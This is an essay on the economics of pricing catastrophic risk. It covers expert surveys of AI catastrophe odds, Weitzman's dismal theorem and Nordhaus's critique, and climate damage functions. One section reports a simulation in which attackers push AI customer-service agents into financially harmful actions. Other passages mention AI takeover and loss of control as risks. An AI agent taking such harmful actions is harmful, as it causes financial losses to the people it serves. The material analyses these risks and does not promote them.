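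The study covered 24 types of risk. Experts judged severity only in areas they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

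If organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

These figures cannot go directly into an expected-loss formula. The catastrophic level for financial losses runs from $100 billion to $10 trillion and beyond. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.3% a year, so the expected loss is about $4.3 billion a year if the catastrophe costs $100 billion and $430 billion a year if it costs $10 trillion. Some experts may have been thinking of deaths or the loss of democracy, with no dollar figure in mind.

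The risks are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and caution against inferring it. The categories also overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding up the categories' expected losses would count some harms twice.

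The study's 95% interval for the highest-rated risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with proven records, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

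Estimates of extinction risk from AI differed widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The expected loss from extinction would vary 48-fold over that range, whatever monetary value an analyst assigned to extinction.

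### When the factors rise together

Breaking a catastrophe into smaller pieces can make it easier to estimate, but multiplying the pieces back together introduces an error of its own. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, demonstrate this for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions instead of only producing text or predictions. They begin with a formula adapted from bank lending:

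expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts or the amount of money. A single attack can increase all three factors at once by making the agent more likely to do something harmful, hiding the damage until it is harder to reverse, and giving the agent access to more of the company's systems.

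Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions with customer-service agents, each with 12 steps at which harm was possible. Attackers interfered in 3% of sessions. In those sessions, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5.

Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. The estimate was too low because high probability, high severity and wide reach occurred together in the few sessions that involved attackers. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, which is 210 times the true expected loss, and attackers were involved in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

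The parameters are illustrative, so 2.1 is not an estimate of how far real calculations fall short. The product of the averages would instead be too high if the most frequent attacks tended to be the least damaging.

A similar error can arise from uncertainty about the factors, even when each is correctly defined. For example, an analyst might think that each step of a nine-step attack, like the ransomware scenario in SaferAI's study, is equally likely to have a 60% or an 80% chance of success. If the nine uncertainties are unrelated, the expected chance of completing the attack is 0.7^9, or 4.0%. But if they all depend on one unknown, such as how much AI helps attackers, then either every step has a 60% chance or every step has an 80% chance, and the expected chance of completing the attack is 7.2%. Experts who agree on the range for every step could therefore still underestimate the product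 by almost a factor of two if they wrongly assume the uncertainties are unrelated.

### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Everything so far has assumed that the catastrophe has a probability that analysts can estimate, well or badly. Some economists argue that certain events instead involve deep uncertainty, in which nobody can credibly state the probabilities or perhaps even list the possible outcomes. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) sets out their case before rejecting it. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead. John Kay and Mervyn King take the same view of catastrophic pandemics, nuclear annihilation and human subjection to robots, which they think people can discuss only through stories.

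Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poorly grounded to justify public policy, though they do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. Forecasters cannot base an estimate on past cases, because none resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent system. They also have no theory of how AI and its governance will develop that is comparable to the one astronomers use to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

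They argue that a good track record on other questions would not settle whom to believe, because scoring methods hardly penalize people who overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the first score better under a common scoring rule.

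That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. More serious exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the rule of three implies that the forecaster is probably overestimating. Track records can therefore reveal inflated estimates of rare events when there are hundreds of similar events to check. An AI takeover does not have that many comparable events, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of their argument.

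Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers cannot avoid using probabilities, whether or not they write them down. He draws on Milton Friedman, who argued that people act as if they had assigned a probability to every possible event. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it tomorrow is very small, even if they say that chance is impossible to estimate.

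A related argument concerns bets. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They spend $1.20 and receive $1 either way. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone willing to take one side of every bet can avoid it only by setting prices that obey the laws of probability.

One objection is that people can decline to bet. Someone who would buy the first ticket for no more than 1 cent and sell it for no less than 30 cannot be trapped in this way and has not committed to any single probability. Phillips-Robins accepts that a person can refuse a wager but points out that an official has to choose a policy. Doing nothing is also a choice, and society suffers if it is the wrong one.

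This shows that officials have to act, but not that their actions reveal a usable number. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. By expected loss, it is worth buying if the yearly chance without it is above 0.02%. An official who buys it might believe that chance is 0.03% or 30%, and the expected loss is a thousand times larger at 30%. An official who turns it down might think the catastrophe is improbable or doubt that the safeguard would work.

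Skeptics also question whether a number extracted in this way can be trusted. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins responds that flawed estimates are a reason to make better ones. He adds that cautious intuitions are subject to the same biases, and that officials need some idea of probability to decide which dangers are too far-fetched to consider. Critics of the forecasts also make judgments about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader of their essay objected that this is also a confident judgment about an uncertain future.

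In practice, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Phillips-Robins wants US agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of policies that affect catastrophic risks, but to treat the results as indications rather than definite answers. He is especially wary when a tiny probability of an enormous harm decides the outcome, because almost any speculative program could then outweigh one that would reliably save thousands of lives. An extraordinary claimed benefit may mean the analysis is wrong, so he would also require a convincing argument in words. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

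How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. If all the credible estimates of the yearly chance lie between 0.1% and 10%, the $1 billion safeguard is worth buying whichever is right. If they run from 0.001% to 1%, whether to buy it depends on which estimate the official chooses. Thirty years without a catastrophe would not rule out any of them.

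## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies to it

Even if an official accepts rough probabilities, an expected-utility calculation can give an infinite answer when there is little evidence about how bad the worst outcomes could be. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proved a result of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and named it the dismal theorem. He was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other catastrophes that might be comparable at their worst.

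### How the infinity arises

The model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future. Weitzman uses a standard utility function in which one more unit of consumption does an amount of good equal to

C^(−η)

The marginal utility of consumption C is C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1. At η = 2, a common estimate, an extra dollar does four times as much good after consumption has halved and 100 times as much after it has fallen by 90%.

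Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that C = e^Y. Marginal utility is then e^(−ηY), and its average, E[e^(−ηY)], is the rate at which society would trade today's consumption for a small, certain addition to future consumption. (This ignores any preference for having things sooner.)

Suppose Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s. The average is then

E[e^(−ηY)] = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

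which is always finite. If μ = 2, consumption typically grows about sevenfold. With η = 2 and s = 1, a certain future unit is worth only 0.14 units today, because the future will probably be much richer. But the value rises to 55 if s is 2, and to 1.2 million if s is 3.

In practice nobody knows s. Weitzman assumes that people estimate it from n past observations, starting from a vague prior in which the probability density of s falls as 1/s^k. After n observations, the density at large s falls as 1/s^(n+k). To get the overall average, we weight the formula above by this density. The formula's value grows exponentially in s², which eventually outpaces a decline by any power of s, so the average is infinite.

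The same result follows from the distribution of Y. Uncertainty about s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, a similar bell curve with fatter tails. At a large distance y below the mean, the density falls as 1/y^(n+k), while marginal utility grows as e^(ηy). More data increase the power n + k, but the density still falls more slowly than marginal utility grows, so average marginal utility stays infinite after any finite number of observations.

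The infinity in Weitzman's theorem comes from how much a little extra consumption would matter to people who had almost none, not from an infinite loss of money. Consumption cannot fall below zero, so the average shortfall from today's level can never exceed today's consumption. Average future consumption in the model is infinite, because the upper tail is as fat as the lower one.

Taken literally, the result means society should give up nearly everything it has today for a little more security in the future. Weitzman does not recommend this, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the model needs a limit somewhere.

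### A floor, and the value of civilization

Weitzman's own limit is a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society dies. Marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to D. The table shows the effect on the example above (η = 2, μ = 2) when the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and the prior has k = 1. Each entry is the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

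| Knowledge of s | Floor at 1% of today's consumption | Floor at 0.1% | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 observations | 0.15 | 0.15 | infinite |
| 4 observations | 20 | 570 | infinite |

With 100 observations, the floor would make a difference only if it were below 10^(−50) of today's consumption. More data therefore help once there is a floor, even though they never remove the infinity without one. Weitzman accepts this but claims that for climate change the relevant evidence is thin and nobody knows where to put the floor, which is the situation in the bottom row.

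To choose a floor, he borrows from the value of a statistical life. Let λ (lambda) be the amount of consumption that society would give up per unit of reduction in its risk of extinction. If η = 2, the floor is

D = 1/(1 + λ)

For an individual, λ is very roughly 100 times a year's consumption, which puts the floor at about 1%. For civilization, Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher, and he tries 1,000. With the same η, the share w of a year's consumption that society would pay to eliminate a probability q of extinction works out as

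w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's own example, removing a 0.5% chance of extinction is worth 83% of consumption at λ = 1,000. It would be worth 33% at λ = 100 and 98% at λ = 10,000.

The product qλ is the expected loss. When it is small, society would pay almost that much to avoid the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction at λ = 1,000, for example, has an expected loss of 0.1% of consumption. But in the 83% example, the expected loss is five times society's annual consumption. Given a value for λ, expected-loss monetization therefore works for small extinction risks but overstates what society could pay to avoid large ones.

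### Are the tails fat enough?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the modeling of climate policy, was the theorem's most prominent critic. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the point with a simpler model. Suppose that, for small c, the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. This is a Pareto tail, and expected marginal utility is finite whenever η is less than a. It therefore becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat (small a) or risk aversion is very strong (large η).

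The theorem's result is infinite at any η above zero because the theorem assumes a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption, which is far more extreme than assuming one for consumption itself. In the four-observation example, consumption is about a third as likely to fall below 0.1% of today's level as below 1%. If consumption itself had a Pareto tail with a = 3, it would be a thousandth as likely.

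Nordhaus then looked for evidence of such tails in falls in output per person over ten-year periods, using data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a at 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative figure, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the infinity to appear, which is higher than economists normally observe.

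That threshold is too high by one because his formula uses the exponent of the density, while his estimates are of the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is one larger. With this corrected, η = 3 is enough when a = 3, and η = 2.4 is enough for the worst declines. Both values fall within the usual range for η, which Pindyck's survey puts at 1.5 to 4. The historical record is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. It also consists of national disasters, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

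Another reply is that the uncertain variable may have a natural limit. Nordhaus cites a rigorous proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that such a limit removes the infinity. For climate change, the variable is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus estimated its ceiling from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. The regression gives about 11°C, which can therefore serve as an upper limit, and Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

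Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that a limit on temperature does not limit harm. Even if physics ruled out warming above 12°C, nobody would know how much welfare would be lost at 10°C or 12°C. He also argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes thin tails, since that means claiming to know the probabilities of outcomes far outside human experience.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine evidence. Weitzman had averaged the 95th-percentile estimates from 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Nordhaus pointed out that this exaggerates the tail if the studies contain independent evidence, because pooling independent evidence should narrow the range. Weitzman replied that the studies were mostly different models, not repeated draws from the same one, and that he would still find the result disturbing if the chance of exceeding that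 average were really 2% instead of 5%. The same question arises for AI whenever someone averages experts' forecasts of catastrophe.

### Does an infinite price mean unlimited spending?

The theorem assigns infinite value to the first small increase in future consumption. Economists including John Horowitz and Andreas Lange have asked whether this value has any bearing on an actual policy.

Suppose society can store x units today and is certain to have them later. The expected marginal value of storing more is then E[(C + x)^(−η)], which is at most x^(−η) and therefore finite for any x above zero. If society stores 10% of today's consumption (x = 0.1) and η = 2, this marginal value is at most 100.

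The best amount to store is also finite. If there is a 1% chance that future consumption would be zero without the stores, and a 99% chance that people will be so rich that they hardly need them, society should store about 9% of its consumption. Even if future consumption were certain to be zero without the stores, society should store only half.

This is a good answer for a loss that reserves can cushion, but not for extinction, because stored goods are useless if nobody survives to consume them. A policy against extinction has to lower its probability. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society would give up nearly everything to eliminate even a minute chance of extinction. The formula for w gives this result as λ grows without limit.

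Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not include policy. Expected utility may depend overwhelmingly on the worst outcomes, but the choice between policies depends only on what each would change. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids should have no effect on how much to spend on deflecting smaller ones. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner accepts that objections about policy relevance and challenges to the fat-tail assumption are formally valid. He groups the remaining criticisms separately, as concerning the utility function.

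### Bounded and unbounded utility

John Geweke found the underlying mathematics in 2001, as Weitzman acknowledges, but presented it as a limitation of this family of utility functions. With the Student-t distribution, expected utility is minus infinity if η is above 1. If η is below 1, it is plus infinity, because the chance of unlimited wealth dominates. It is finite only at η = 1. A small change in someone's attitude to risk should not move expected utility from minus infinity to plus infinity.

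Nordhaus gives an example of what unbounded utility requires. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion and η is above 1, society should spend the money whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging has the same structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a well-known version. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously tomorrow. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal then hands over the wallet, because even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify the trade.

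If no reward can be worth more than some amount B, an offer with probability p is worth at most p × B, and Pascal can refuse once p is small enough. But a similar limit on how bad a death toll can be would mean that, past some point, doubling the toll makes almost no difference. Pascal could instead reason that the mugger is less likely to keep a bigger promise. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, raising the offer makes it less attractive. The dismal theorem describes a case where the probability falls too slowly for this reasoning to work.

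Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, puts the limit on marginal utility in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). He agrees that an extra unit of consumption is extremely valuable to people close to starvation, but sees no reason to call it infinitely valuable. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so marginal utility is (1 + T)^η. He compares a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution of warming with a fat-tailed (Pareto) one, both of which give a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C.

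With η = 2 and no limit, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat tail. The next table shows the results of his formulas with limits at different points.

| Consumption level at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

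In the top row, the thin tail gives the stronger case for action because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of exceeding 2°C compared with 23% for the fat tail. Pindyck also shows that a thin tail with a slightly higher average can justify more spending than the fat one over a much wider range. Raising the thin tail's average from 2°C to 3°C moves the crossover from about 10°C to about 26°C, where 96% of consumption is lost. He concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself.

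Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, answers these replies by calling the infinity a "side show". His main concern is how much the answer depends on details that nobody can check. The fat-tail column supports this. Any limit makes the result finite, but lowering the limit from 6% of normal consumption to 0.1% makes the result more than 17 times larger.

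Bounding utility itself, as Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch proposed, leaves the same question open. No constant value of η will do, because utility has no floor when η is above 1 and no ceiling when it is below 1. One function that has both is

U = C/(a + C)

where a is a small number. If a = 0.01, people's aversion to risk at today's consumption is 1.98, and marginal utility at zero consumption is about 10,000 times today's. If a = 0.001, their aversion to risk is 1.998 and the limit is about a million. Economists estimate this kind of aversion from how people invest and insure themselves, and no such study could tell 1.98 from 1.998. Ordinary behavior therefore cannot show which limit is right, although one is 100 times the other.

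Weitzman illustrates the problem with a calculation he admits is easy to criticize. He takes a 5% chance of 10°C of warming, treats that much warming as the death of humanity, and values each life at 200 years of income, the usual US figure. The expected loss is ten years of income per person. Discounting the distant future would lower this estimate, and counting the loss of humanity as more than the sum of individual deaths would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

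### What carries over to AI

Some of the theorem's conditions plausibly hold for AI. Past experience provides little evidence about how bad the worst outcomes could be, and no established knowledge rules out global damage. Nordhaus, like Weitzman, mentions the possibility in passing, listing "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention.

Weitzman's reasons for worrying less about some other catastrophes suggest a way to judge AI. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to estimate that a giant impact is very unlikely. He is also not very worried about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes and rejected most of them. In his model, n or k is large in both cases. He does not apply this test to runaway computers, but advanced AI has neither a long record of similar events nor an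 accepted theory that limits the damage.

The AI counterpart to temperature is less clear. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and the theorem treats their studies as observations for estimating s. Researchers can measure an AI system's computing power or benchmark scores, but nobody has shown how much an increase in either would reduce worldwide consumption. Without such a variable, it is hard to say what n and k refer to, and the theorem is an analogy for AI rather than a result about it.

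The theorem may not be needed for some AI catastrophes. If extinction either happens or does not, the formula for w needs only a probability and a value for λ. Pindyck argues similarly that a significant chance of a near-existential climate disaster is reason enough to act, if action would help, whatever the shape of the tail. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters. At λ = 100, eliminating that risk would be worth 75% of one year's consumption using the experts' median and 28% using the forecasters'. At λ = 1,000, the figures are 97% and 79%. Placing a higher value on civilization makes the disagreement about probability matter less, because both payments approach the whole year's consumption.

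Spending to prevent AI catastrophes would also compete with spending on other dangers. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Together they would require 120%, so society would have to spend less than 10% on at least some of them.

The decision is harder when the safeguard carries a catastrophic risk of its own. Weitzman compares his position to fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full coverage and an equally credible one says it does not, the owner should lean toward buying it, because being wrong without insurance is so much worse. This reasoning assumes that the insurance cannot itself cause a disaster. Weitzman recognizes the problem for climate policy, where buried carbon dioxide might escape, and says that analysts should weigh the tails of proposed solutions as well. Narayanan and Kapoor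 warn that restrictions on AI would probably backfire, which raises the same problem.

If both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, the theorem cannot rank them. With a floor under consumption, they can be compared, and the ranking depends on the difference in their probabilities of catastrophe. If λ = 1,000 and a safeguard reduces the chance of extinction from 0.5% to 0.3%, society should be willing to pay up to 67% of a year's consumption for it. If the safeguard also created a new 0.1% risk, that would fall to 50%. If the new risk were 0.2% or more, the safeguard would not be worth buying at any price, no matter how large λ was.

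## What climate damage functions show about pricing extreme outcomes

Weighing a safeguard against the danger it reduces requires estimating how much harm each outcome would do. Climate economists have made such estimates since the early 1990s using a damage function, a formula that converts a physical change, such as degrees of warming, into lost output or consumption. Climate change is a favorable case for this approach because scientists can measure what drives it and have good physical models of how it works.

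### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a price

An integrated assessment model combines models of the economy and the climate. The most widely used is DICE, which Nordhaus has revised several times since about 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version.

In DICE, economic activity emits carbon dioxide, part of which stays in the atmosphere and traps heat. Each doubling of the atmospheric concentration eventually adds about 3°C. The damage function turns this warming into a percentage loss of world output, which leaves less to consume or invest. To price emissions, the modeler calculates how much one more ton of carbon dioxide would reduce consumption in each future year, discounts those losses so that later ones count for less, and adds them up to get the social cost of carbon.

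A rough calculation shows how to price a ton of carbon dioxide with a damage function. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* uses a range of 0.42 to 0.82°C of warming per trillion tons of carbon dioxide. At 0.6°C, one ton warms the planet by 0.6 trillionths of a degree. Under the DICE damage function, when the world is already 2°C warmer than before industrialization, further warming costs about 1.4% of output per degree. If the world produces $150 trillion a year, the extra ton costs about $1.25 a year. If that loss is permanent, its present value is $42 at a discount rate of 3% and $125 at 1%.

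DICE also lets temperature and output change over time. It gives a social cost of $66 for a ton emitted in 2020 under current policies, in 2019 dollars. The cost is $32 with a constant discount rate of 5% and $485 with a constant rate of 1%.

### Where the curves separate

If T is warming in degrees Celsius since preindustrial times, the damage function in DICE-2023 is

share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

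The formula gives a loss of 3.1% at 3°C, 12.5% at 6°C and 34.7% at 10°C. The 10°C figure is far outside the formula's intended range. In the 2023 working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the formula for large temperature increases, because they calibrated it only for warming of 1 to 4°C.

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, deliberately extended an earlier version of the DICE function to see what it implied. In that version, the fraction of consumption that remains is

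1 / [1 + (T/20.46)²]

Weitzman found it hard to believe that 10°C of warming would cost only 19% of consumption. He proposed a steeper function that leaves 50% of consumption at 6°C and 1% at 12°C:

1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

Weitzman had some reasons for choosing those two points. In one survey, experts expected 6°C of warming to trigger an average of three out of five major tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Another study found that at 11 to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would, at least once a year, be fatal after about six hours of exposure. But neither study estimates how much consumption would be lost, and Weitzman invites readers to substitute their own guesses.

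The table shows the percentage lost under each function.

| Warming | Earlier DICE | DICE-2023 | Weitzman's steeper function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10°C | 19.3% | 34.7% | 96.7% |
| 12°C | 25.6% | 49.9% | 99.0% |

The world has so far warmed by less than 2°C. At 2°C, Weitzman's function differs from the earlier DICE function by about a twentieth of a percentage point, which is far too little to detect in economic data. Past experience therefore supports both curves equally, even though they differ by 77 percentage points at 10°C.

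The choice of damage function has a large effect on expected loss. Weitzman considers greenhouse gases stabilizing at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about 2.7 times the preindustrial level. If warming follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of eventually exceeding 6°C is about 19%. The expected loss is then about 5% of consumption with the earlier DICE function and 25% with the steeper one. Almost all of the difference comes from warming above 4°C.

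The choice of damage function can still matter after heavy discounting. Weitzman assumes that all the damage arrives 150 years from now and discounts it at 6% a year, so a dollar of damage counts as about a hundredth of a cent today. People today would then pay almost nothing to avoid high greenhouse gas concentrations under the quadratic function, but under the steeper one the worst outcomes are bad enough to outweigh the discounting.

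### Is a poor estimate better than none?

Weitzman writes that all damage functions, including his own, are "made up", especially for extreme situations. Pindyck similarly argues that the damage functions in integrated assessment models have almost no basis in theory or data at high temperatures, so a precise carbon price suggests knowledge that nobody has.

Barrage and Nordhaus agree that reliable long-run estimates are extremely difficult to produce, but consider them indispensable for balancing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. A government that adopts a rule costing $100 per ton avoided and rejects one costing $200 has put a value on carbon, whether or not it publishes one. An explicit estimate at least lets critics examine how it was made. Of the 3.1% loss at 3°C in DICE-2023, for example, 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published studies and 1.0 from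 a study of tipping points. The remaining 0.5 is the modelers' own allowance for what the studies leave out, including biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

This is a good defense of the function at 3°C but a weak one at 10°C, where there are no studies to synthesize. Someone who distrusts the model at high temperatures can still use it. The policy that maximizes welfare in DICE-2023 allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100 and makes the world $120 trillion better off than current policies do. Keeping warming below 2°C gains $107 trillion. If DICE is right, the stricter limit would cost about $12 trillion, and an official who fears that the true curve is steeper can decide whether that is a reasonable price for insurance.

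### Damage to output or to growth

DICE applies its percentage loss to the level of output. If warming makes output 0.5% lower than it would be without warming, the loss is still 0.5% after 80 years at the same temperature. Warming might instead slow economic growth, say from 2% to 1.5% a year. The loss in the first year would again be about 0.5%, but it would compound, and after 80 years output would be nearly a third lower.

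Economists cannot tell from one hot year which kind of damage has occurred, because they have to see whether output catches up once the temperature returns to normal. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes how Nath and colleagues followed each country's GDP for years after an unexpected change in temperature, then divided the cumulative change in GDP by the cumulative change in temperature. In a country with an average temperature of 15°C, the effects on GDP persisted, partly because the temperature was slow to return to normal.

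Several findings count against a permanent effect of temperature on economic growth. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) objects to regressions that explain a country's growth rate by its temperature, because they imply that climate determines how fast an economy grows. It cites work by Lakhtakia and McKitrick in which allowing for delayed effects turned a permanent effect into a temporary one. In *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025), the effect of temperature on growth was no longer statistically significant when the researchers restricted one database to the countries covered by another.

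### How one country changed a global estimate

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tried to measure how long effects on growth last. Their study, *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, April 2024), used economic data for regions within countries and included rainfall and daily temperature swings as well as average temperatures. They projected that by mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change (likely range 11% to 29%), at an annual cost of $38 trillion.

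Three other researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, then removed one country at a time from the data. According to the Daily Herald, every removal except Uzbekistan's changed the results only slightly. The dataset showed Uzbek output falling by almost 90% in 2000. The Times of Central Asia reported that without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

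The fall was an error. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, which created a false break between them and the later data. The authors corrected the figures, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources and added a control for long-run trends. They also widened the margin of error, because neighboring regions tend to have good and bad years together and so provide less independent evidence than the original analysis assumed.

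The revised estimate of the loss was 17%, with a likely range of 6% to 31%. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the annual cost at $32 trillion. The 17% estimate is still almost three times the 6% that the critics obtained by leaving out Uzbekistan. The revision changed the model as well as the data, so the result evidently depends on modeling choices too.

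The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, because the changes were too large for a correction, and said they would submit a new version. Christof Schötz, who wrote a second critique, had argued that the original results were not statistically significant once properly corrected. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection because it allowed for links between nearby regions but not between distant ones in the same economic zone. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that when the paper was retracted, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had just used it to update its climate scenarios.

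A single country can matter this much because these studies pool many places and estimate one relationship for all of them. Curtin, summarizing an April 2026 working paper with Matt Burgess, says that removing six of more than 6,000 observations from an influential 2015 study by Burke and colleagues weakened its estimated effect by about a quarter. Some influential observations recorded disasters unrelated to the weather. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's post-Soviet collapse in a cold one, and both affect what the regression predicts for the United States.

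### Local or global temperature

The largest recent estimates come from a different kind of data. Most studies test whether a country's economy does worse when it is unusually hot there. They typically compare countries within the same year, which cancels out any effect shared by the whole world. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that this leaves out much of the damage, because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on global conditions, especially in the oceans.

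One study estimated the economic effect of warming from natural fluctuations in global temperature, such as those caused by El Niño and volcanic eruptions. It used two datasets, one covering 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and the other 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. In the first, the estimated effect of a fluctuation scaled up to 1°C peaked at a 14% reduction in world GDP per person after six years, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%. In the second, the reduction reached 18% after five years.

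These fluctuations fade, so the temperature soon falls back to about half a degree above its trend. To estimate the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, Bilal and Känzig used the same ratio of cumulative changes as Nath and colleagues. This gave losses of 22% and 34% for the two datasets. When they applied the same method to local temperatures, the estimated loss was only 3%, in line with earlier studies.

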